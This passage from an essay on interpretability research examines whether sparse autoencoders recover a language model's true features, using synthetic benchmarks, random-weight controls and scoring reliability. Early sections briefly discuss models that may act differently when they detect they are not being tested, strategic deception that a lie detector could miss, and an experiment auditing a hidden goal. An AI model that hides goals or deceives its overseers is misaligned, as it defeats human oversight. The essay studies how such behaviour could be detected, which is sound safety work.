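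However, the example also shows that what a direction stands for can affect the conclusion. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that the direction contained some concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it might then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the same measured rate would have meant almost the opposite. They doubt that this happened, but say it is important to check.

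### When a description fails outside the tests

A description can serve its purpose on every tested input and then fail where safety matters most. Researchers test models in situations they can think of and set up safely, but the most dangerous behaviour may occur in situations nobody thought to create, or only when the model detects that it isn't being tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite directions that steer a model well on familiar prompts but unreliably on others, and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

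*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds a worry about incentives. Methods that examine a model's internals require a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic programme they compete with simpler methods that treat the model as a black box. Researchers will keep the methods that beat the simpler ones on the chosen measure, which may not be the ones that produce understanding.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept much of this. In their example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. They propose to keep testing the proxy on different kinds of data and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. They also say that a proxy task can test understanding directly. The hidden-goal experiment did so, because the researchers who searched for the goal did not know what it was. The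 test was still imperfect, because the researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, describes a hope of picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Combining techniques helps only if they fail on different inputs. Monitoring activations and reading the model's written reasoning might both miss the same well-hidden plan.

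The reply is reasonable as a policy, since no rival method offers a guarantee either. The parameter decomposition of a small language model, which is meant to find the network's own variables, also failed when the search for harmful changes ran long enough. But attacking a proxy reveals only the failures that someone thinks to look for, so some danger remains.

Predicting behaviour in untested situations is itself a demanding purpose. Of the three descriptions of the egg-and-cube network, only the one based on colour and shape could predict the answer for a combination missing from the twenty pictures. A defender of the purpose view can therefore agree that safety requires descriptions close to the variables the network computes with. The remaining disagreement is whether a language model has a single best description of that kind, or several that predict equally well but divide the network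 up differently.

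## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance

Because nobody can list a language model's true features, researchers also train sparse autoencoders on artificial activations. They pick a direction for each ground-truth feature, randomly choose which features are present in each example and how strongly, and add up the directions, weighted by strength. The autoencoder receives only the sums. After training, the researchers compare its dictionary with the ground-truth directions.

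The procedure assumes the process view, with the experimenter acting as the generating process, and it makes the linear representation hypothesis true by construction. Because no network produces these activations and no later layer reads them, the procedure can only test whether training would find the right directions if activations really were sparse sums, not whether an autoencoder finds what a network uses.

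### Scoring recovery

The simplest score for each ground-truth feature is its highest cosine similarity to any latent's decoder direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a layer with 100 dimensions, 3,200 random directions will usually include one with a similarity of about a third to any given feature, so only much higher values are evidence that the autoencoder has recovered the feature.

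This score allows one latent to stand in for several features. If f₁ and f₂ are at right angles and a latent points halfway between them, its similarity to both is 0.71, even if every other latent is useless. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by pairing latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total:

MCC = average of |wⱼ·fᵢ| over all pairs of a latent j and its feature i

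Here wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. If the only other latent in the example is at right angles to both features, the MCC is (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35. Joshi and colleagues used a score of the same name on real texts, but it compared the values of latents with labels rather than comparing directions.

A third score, F1, measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

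F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is present in 100 examples, and the latent fires on 90 of them and on 30 other examples. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. In practice, some latents do well on F1 and badly on direction, and others do the reverse.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made about 20 of them active in each example, independently of one another. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, on the sums of the active features. Both settings match the true values, which are unknown for a language model.

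In the easier version of the experiment, every feature occurred equally often, in one example out of 160. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK found a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction.

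Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its hard limit of 20 latents per activation allows fewer alternative solutions. This is a guess, and it is slightly surprising because the true number of active features varies from example to example, mostly between 15 and 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can follow that variation.

In the second version, the feature frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about six in a hundred down to three in a million. All four autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

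Differences in feature frequency explain part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. The most common 8 per cent of features here account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can lower its loss substantially without recovering most of the features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg had predicted that a dictionary too small for all the features would recover the most prevalent ones, but these dictionaries missed the rare features even though they had room for every feature.

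But three of the four designs also failed when all features were equally common, so there must be another cause. In a crowded space, many combinations of directions can rebuild the same activation. Even a dictionary of 3,200 random directions, unrelated to the features, can reach an explained variance of about 0.9 with a 20-step search. Each step finds the direction closest to the activation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, and leaves the rest for the next step. The closest direction has a similarity of about a third, so each step removes about a ninth of the remaining squared length, and roughly (8/9)²⁰, or 9 per cent, is left at the end. This is a rough calculation, and the one-step encoder of a sparse autoencoder cannot carry out such a search. Still, if random directions can do this well, an explained variance of 0.71 is no evidence that any direction in the autoencoder's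 dictionary is right.

The one-step encoder may do better with wrong directions than with right ones. If it reads each feature along its true direction, a feature of strength 1 gives a reading of about 1. But the other active features add noise of about ±0.5, so some 50 of the 3,180 absent features will read above 1 by chance. An encoder that kept the 20 highest readings would then select more absent features than present ones. The TopK autoencoder has the same kind of encoder and still found the right directions, so this cannot be the full explanation either. Training clearly matters, but nobody has fully explained how.

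Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, because theirs leaves out correlations between features. I would be less sure of that if the layer were also larger.

Their layer has one active feature for every five dimensions, which is more crowded than researchers usually assume a language model's layers to be. A larger layer would reduce the interference, but correlations would add new problems. TopK's success may not carry over either. On a language model, TopK autoencoders did little better than versions with partly random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the success was an artefact of the simplified setup.

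### A benchmark with families of features

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has a larger layer and more structure. It contains 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The most common features occur in up to 40 per cent of examples and the rarest in about one in two thousand. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. The features also have weak random correlations with one another.

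The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that autoencoders for language models also always have fewer latents than the model has features. They tested five designs. One of them, the matching pursuit autoencoder, replaces the one-step encoder with the search described above, picking one latent at a time and subtracting its contribution before picking the next.

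The Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, although its reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both recovery scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar results, in between those two. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of these five designs at different values of L0, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A random direction would score about 0.15, so all of them had learned a good deal, but none came close to full recovery.

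Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain the information in a form that a linear readout can use, and the autoencoders' F1 is lower because they do not isolate it as well.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They scored similarity by averaging the best cosine similarities between true and learned features.

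| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, is clearly best here, and Matryoshka, first in their tests, is last. The two groups used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave their Matryoshka autoencoder an extra loss to revive dead latents, which had been a particular problem for it at low L0. Until someone tests all the designs under the same conditions, it is safer to treat the rankings as results about particular training recipes than about the designs.

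The matching pursuit result is easier to explain, because a search can improve reconstruction by using directions that overlap with the activation by accident. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the size of the layer from 256 to 1,536 dimensions while keeping the same features. In smaller layers, where the features overlap more, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its recovery scores fell. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest to whatever part of an activation remains to be reconstructed has a similarity of about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and 0.22 in 256. By the same rough calculation as before, 25 steps would remove about a third of a random activation's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 70 per cent in 256, whether or not any of the directions matched a real feature.

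The search used by Barin-Pacela and colleagues worked almost perfectly, which seems to conflict with this result, but they gave it the true dictionary. A powerful search helps to read off features once the directions are right. While the directions are still being learned, however, it can make wrong ones work well enough that training does little to correct them.

### Absorption

When one feature is a special case of another, this causes an error called absorption, in which the latent for the specific feature partly replaces the latent for the general one. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for the features "dog" and "golden retriever". A text about a golden retriever has the activation p + c, and a text about any other dog has the activation p. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly.

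| Text | Activation | Values of latents for p and c | Values of latents for p and p + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| another dog | p | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| golden retriever | p + c | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The first dictionary is the correct one. The second needs only one active latent for a golden retriever, because the latent for p + c already supplies the dog part and the dog latent is inactive. If one dog text in five is about a golden retriever, the correct dictionary uses an average of 1.2 active latents per dog text and the second uses 1. Any training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the wrong dictionary. The L1 penalty also favours it because, with decoder directions of length one, the latent values for a golden retriever add up to 2 in the correct dictionary and √2 (about 1.41) in the wrong one.

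A simple encoder can produce this behaviour. If the dog latent's encoder direction is p − c, its value is 1 − 1 = 0 for a golden retriever and 1 for any other dog. The other latent only needs c as its encoder direction.

Each kind of score shows only one of the two errors. The dog latent has exactly the right direction but fires on only 80 per cent of dog texts, so its F1 is 0.89. The golden retriever latent fires at exactly the right times, but its similarity to c is only 0.71, and adding its direction to an activation would also add "dog".

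The texts on which the dog latent fires are all about dogs, so reading them would not reveal a problem. Finding the missing golden retrievers would require a search for texts about dogs on which the latent does not fire. If every common breed had its own latent, the dog latent might hardly fire at all. On the process view, these gaps are clearly errors, because "dog" was one of the variables that produced the data. On the data view, this is less clear, because "a dog, but not a golden retriever" is also a regularity in the texts.

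The Matryoshka autoencoder probably recovered features well in the benchmark because its nested training reduces absorption. The nested parts of its dictionary were the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents and the full 4,096. Suppose the smallest part has a latent for dogs but none for golden retrievers. That part's squared error on a golden retriever, p + c, is 2 if the dog latent doesn't fire and only 1 if it fires at strength 1. Training therefore favors keeping the dog latent active on golden retrievers, and a later latent then needs to add only c. Reconstruction is poorer, however, because the early latents have to serve all the nested parts at once, while explained variance measures only the full reconstruction. A golden retriever also now takes up two of the limited number of active latents.

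### Hedging between correlated features

The nested parts create another problem, because a part with one latent for the whole family has to rebuild both p and p + c with a single direction. If one in five dog texts is about a golden retriever, the direction with the smallest average error is roughly 0.97p + 0.23c rather than p, so the latent mixes in some "golden retriever" because the two features occur together. Chanin and other colleagues call this hedging. It occurs whenever an autoencoder has too few latents for the features and some of the features left out are correlated with those it represents.

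Every autoencoder trained at the benchmark's recommended width is in this position, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. In the post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin tests how much this limits feature recovery. He gave a decoder of that width the exact strengths of the true features, as a perfect encoder would, and trained only the directions. The MCC reached about 0.87. Since the encoder's role was filled perfectly, the remaining gap comes from the reconstruction loss, which is lower when the directions include a little of the missing features.

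In the same post, Chanin describes having the language model Claude Opus 4.6 propose and test changes to the autoencoder in a loop, with occasional suggestions from him. On the benchmark, the F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and the MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes replaced the one-step encoder with a short series of refinements, a method from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. With more than three refinements, explained variance rose further but the latents no longer matched the features well, much as with matching pursuit.

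These gains show that sparse autoencoders can exceed the earlier F1 scores, but the gains are weaker evidence about language models. Chanin suspects that much of the improvement is specific to this artificial dataset, where the loop had tested every idea. On a language model, the new encoder seemed to fail at the setting that had worked best, and at gentler settings he could not distinguish its effect from noise.

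### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder can also have enough latents but too few active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the average number of active latents, L0, should equal the average number of features present, and that a lower L0 corrupts the dictionary. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, however, and compare designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity.

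Two features at right angles are enough to see why. Suppose f₁ occurs alone half of the time and together with f₂ the other half, and the autoencoder may use only one latent. If the latent points along f₁, it rebuilds the first case exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 in the second. Now tilt it towards f₂ by an angle θ:

error with f₁ alone = sin²θ
error with both = 1 − sin 2θ

For a small angle θ, the first error grows by only θ², while the second falls by about 2θ. A slight tilt away from the true direction therefore lowers the total. The total is lowest at about 32 degrees, where it is 0.38 instead of 1.

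*Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates the effect with five features in 20 dimensions, two of them active on average. One feature, f₀, is positively correlated with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, an autoencoder that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training, and its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of f₀. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the components became negative too. They point out that this would affect nearly everything in language, since most topics exclude most others. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

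A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the correct dictionary. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, although many latents were still correct. The cause of mixing is different when too many latents are active, presumably because sparsity no longer rules out mixtures of the true features.

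At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that whenever L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training will not settle on it from any starting point.

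The starting L0 also matters. Autoencoders whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones, because the mixtures learned early are hard to undo. Starting too high is therefore safer than starting too low. The results of Korznikov and colleagues on SynthSAEBench are consistent with this. All four of their designs scored higher with 100 active latents than with 20, when the true number was 34.

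Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, but *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect way to estimate it. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions should be lowest near the correct L0. This held in the artificial data, and in Gemma-2-2B the L0 chosen this way matched the one that gave the best results on probing tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in common use have an L0 that is too low. The match with probing results is encouraging, but a good probing score is only indirect evidence that the features are correct.

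There may also be no single best L0 when the dictionary is too narrow. In SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 makes latents fire on more of a feature's occurrences, but also more often when the feature is absent. Chanin found that MCC stayed high at high L0, while F1 peaked and then declined in most designs. Someone who wants accurate directions for steering might therefore choose a different autoencoder from someone who wants an accurate detector.

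### From artificial data to language models

None of the last three errors can explain the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, because the features were independent and had no families, and the width and L0 were correct. Interference and the course of training were enough to make three designs fail. In a language model, all of these causes could act together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum test. They argue that if autoencoders fail when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, they are unlikely to work on real models, and researchers cannot blame the failures on curved features or other departures from the hypothesis. This argument counts against the general claim that training finds whatever sparse directions exist. It is less conclusive about any particular language model, because artificial data can also be harder than real data.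 The directions in these experiments are random, whereas a trained network may arrange its features so that those that occur together interfere less.

Comparing a benchmark with a language model by geometry alone can mislead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a layer the size of Gemma-2-2B's. But *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) points out that an overlap has an effect only when both features are active. The paper multiplies the overlap by the average product of the two features' strengths, which is zero for features that never occur together, however similar their directions. Two layers with the same overlaps can therefore differ greatly in how hard it is to separate their features.

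Some evidence suggests that the benchmark resembles real models in relevant ways. On language models too, Matryoshka autoencoders score well on probing tasks despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but score poorly on probing, and supervised probes beat both. The general pattern also held across different correlation strengths, feature frequencies and family depths. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess all these settings, and similar rankings on the benchmark and on language models can have different causes.

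Success on artificial data supports even weaker conclusions. If an autoencoder recovered every feature, that would show only that it works for one kind of sparse sum, and a language model's activations may not be of that kind. The result would justify trying the design on a real model, where scores measure recovery less directly.

Artificial data can also be used to check the standard tests of autoencoders, because its true features are known. Chanin adapted several of these tests to his 35 autoencoders and compared the results with how well each autoencoder had recovered the true features. Probes that could use 16 latents identified single features with an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. On this test, a perfect autoencoder built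 from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Autoencoders missed most of the rare features even when they had enough latents to represent each one. So if a real model's dictionary has no latent for a rare concept, that is only weak evidence that the activations don't contain it. A latent's failure to activate on a particular text is also weak evidence that its concept is absent there, because a more specific latent may have absorbed it.

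## Whether scores on language models show that anything learned was found

The true features of a language model are unknown, unlike those of artificial activations, so researchers use proxy scores that measure properties a correct dictionary should have. Besides explained variance, the most common scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent fires, how well a few latents identify a known concept, and whether editing latents changes one of the model's answers without affecting others.

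A high score is evidence of a learned feature only if the score would be lower if nothing had been learned. Learning happens twice, first when the language model trains on text and then when the autoencoder trains on the model's activations. Researchers have tried removing the first kind of learning by giving networks random weights, and the second by holding parts of an autoencoder at random values while training the rest.

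### How the scores work

Automated interpretability scoring tests whether a description of a latent predicts which texts it fires on. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each autoencoder and collected up to 15 of the texts on which each latent fired most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, used these texts to write a brief description of the latent, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict whether the latent had fired on each of 100 texts, 50 on which it had and 50 random texts on which it had not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

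A latent can score very well on this test while missing many of the cases its description covers. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a latent fires on half of those texts and on nothing else. The description "harmful requests" fits all 50 of the test texts on which the latent fired. Only about one random text in 2,000 contains a harmful request that the latent missed, so the other 50 texts will almost never include one, and the score will be close to 1.

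Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. The researcher collects labelled texts, for example some in French and some in other languages, and finds the latent whose average value differs most between the two groups. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from that latent alone, and its accuracy on new texts is the score. If the latent fires on 60 per cent of the French texts and 4 per cent of the others, a classifier that answers "French" whenever it fires will be right on 78 per cent of a balanced set. In other versions, the classifier uses five or more latents. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept fairly well by luck.

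Causal editing tests whether latents separate the attributes of a thing. A researcher takes a sentence about Paris, replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and puts the rebuilt activation back into the model. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit with no effect would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5.

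### Networks with random weights

In an early, informal test on the small model Pythia-70M, a few researchers trained autoencoders on its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They then randomised the model's weights and trained new autoencoders. Most latents from the random network fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, and randomised everything else, the best latents responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Latents from the trained network looked much better, so it seemed that a person could tell by inspecting them whether a network had learned anything.

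Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version with automated scores, and most of the difference disappeared. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on activations from many layers. They compared each trained model with several random ones. For some, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and either kept or replaced the embedding. Another was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word never had the same starting vector twice.

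Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used them to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the latent. Across model sizes and layers, the scores for trained and random networks were far closer to each other than to the control's. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

The low scores for the control are important, because they mean that the scoring does detect when activations have no stable relation to the text. Random weights do not destroy that relation. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Σ aᵢfᵢ, and the next step multiplies it by a random matrix W. Then

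Wx = Σ aᵢ(Wfᵢ)

The directions change but the strengths aᵢ do not, so the sum is still sparse. Tokens are extremely sparse, since each position in a text holds exactly one. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with a ReLU, and the sparse structure survived and may even have become clearer. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve such structure or add to it.

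An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "man" in a network that has learned nothing, and the description "the word man" will predict the latent's activations almost perfectly. This latent is correct on the data view, but it cannot be a variable that the network learned to compute with.

The two experiments agree that random networks yield latents for single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by working out how each latent's total activation is spread over the vocabulary. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the spread is

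H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "man" has a spread of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent topics and contexts more than words, but it stayed low in random networks. The measure cannot serve as a score by itself, because the noise control had a high spread in every layer. A latent that fires on many tokens and still fits a short description is better evidence of learning than a latent with only one of these properties.

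The experiments disagree about how many of a random network's latents make sense, and differences in design may explain part of this. For Pythia-70M, the larger study's autoencoders had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. At most 320 latents could therefore fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, so the patternless latents that dominated the informal experiment could not have dominated here. The larger study also used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and a token's starting vector remains part of that total. The informal experiment also used no scores. Another early comparison reportedly also found similar automated scores for random and trained networks, with the trained network doing better only after the researchers allowed for single-token latents.

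### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, using 73,728 latents for the first and 131,072 for the second. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary autoencoder:

- Frozen decoder: every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
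- Frozen encoder: every encoder direction keeps its random starting value, so chance largely decides which texts make a latent fire. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: decoder directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

In the headline figures, the restricted versions score close to full training. They reached an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85, an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90, a probing accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72, and a causal editing score of 0.73 against 0.72. However, each figure for the restricted versions comes from whichever one did best on that score. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

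| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches full training in every column. When the decoder is completely frozen, explained variance drops to 0.57, and even then the decoder's directions contain some information about the model, because they were sampled to match the covariance of real activations. When the directions are sampled uniformly, explained variance drops to 0.43.

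The encoder can explain the frozen decoder's good probing result. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, which the encoder determines, and in this version the encoder was trained without restriction. To show this, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder so that each latent received another latent's direction. The autoencoder's interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and its probing accuracy at 0.86, but its causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

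The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant comparison for those two scores, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Some of them still had sensible descriptions, so judging a dictionary by its best examples can mislead. Chanin found a similar gap with an autoencoder that had random weights and a threshold set so that the usual number of latents fired. It scored 0.69 for interpretability, while the trained one scored 0.79.

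The causal editing results are informative only at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the 0.5 for an edit with no effect. One of the frozen autoencoders on Llama-3-8B failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. Because a failed autoencoder scored so close to a trained one, similar scores there are very weak evidence that frozen and trained autoencoders work equally well.

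Across all layers and designs, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that the restricted versions match full training is therefore too strong. But the gaps are small, and many researchers had treated these scores as evidence of recovered features.

### Whether a soft-frozen decoder is random

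The soft-frozen version had the highest causal editing score in the table. Korznikov and colleagues chose its limit after noticing that, in one ordinary training run, most decoder directions were still close to where they had started when explained variance reached 0.80, after 5 per cent of training. Explained variance ended at 0.86. They suspected that autoencoders achieve most of their reconstruction by slightly adjusting a random dictionary, without discovering new directions.

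They also calculated the chance that a given feature direction lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. In 2,304 dimensions, that chance is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so it is virtually impossible for any latent to reach a similarity of 0.8 or more to that feature.

But a latent can learn a great deal about a feature without coming that close. A direction at the limit has the form

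d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. If r happens to be at right angles to a feature f, training can choose u = f, and the latent's similarity to the feature is then 0.6. A random direction in this space typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The limit allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom when almost every direction starts nearly perpendicular to anything of interest. The encoder, meanwhile, has no restriction at all.

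Tighter limits give some idea of how much this freedom matters. The last row below gives results for the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random, as in the soft-frozen versions.

| Required similarity to the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 (no movement) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.56 |

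Letting each direction turn by 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and recovers most of the lost causal editing score. Because these small turns are learned and improve the scores this much, I would not call the soft-frozen version random, and its success is poor evidence that random directions score well. It is good evidence that an autoencoder can do well on causal editing even when every one of its decoder directions is mostly noise, so a high score on that test gives no assurance that any particular direction is accurate.

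### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders. Chanin checked whether each test ranked his 35 autoencoders, trained on artificial activations, in the same order as the MCC, which compares their directions with the true ones. He measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

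Sparse probing did reasonably well. For single features that the dictionary had room for, its rank correlation with the MCC was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. For features too rare for the dictionary to include, the correlation with one latent was close to zero, as it should be. Two other tests did badly. One deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession, for example, and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. At its usual setting of ten deleted latents, its correlation with the MCC was −0.03. The other test removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. Its correlation with the MCC was 0.65 with ten latents deleted but −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score lower when 500 were deleted. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores on both tests with 500 deleted latents fell as training went on, as if training had made the autoencoders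 worse.

This check could not include automated interpretability or causal editing, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe and artificial activations have no later layers for an edit to affect. Nobody has yet compared these two scores with known answers in this way, although they seem most like evidence of what a latent means and does.

Scores also vary randomly between runs. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be credible. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. A gap like the one between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to be conclusive in a single run, and the averages over three runs did not differ significantly either. Some frozen and trained autoencoders may appear tied only because the test misses small differences.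 A newer version of probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences of 0.004 with one latent, so the frozen comparisons would be worth repeating with it.

Choosing between similar designs is harder still. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On one-latent probing with the standard datasets, a different variant scored best in each round of training, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have picked the best design mostly by luck.

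### Proposed repairs

Several researchers have proposed better tests, each addressing a real weakness. A useful check on each test is whether a single-token latent from a random network would pass it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) study how often a latent fails to fire on texts where it should. They collect 15 short texts on which a latent fires and ask a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They don't give the model a description of the latent, because a poor description could make a good latent look unreliable.

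They applied the test to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were a fair test, they asked people to compare some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. People rated 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it.

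About 6 per cent of these highly rated latents were unreliable, but the true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the latents they sampled. These fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. Absorption would produce this pattern, because more specific latents would fire in place of a general latent in more cases.

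Sensitivity is a worthwhile addition to interpretability scoring, but it does not show whether the network learned anything. A random network's latent for "man" would probably fire on nearly every new text containing the word, and so would easily score high on sensitivity.

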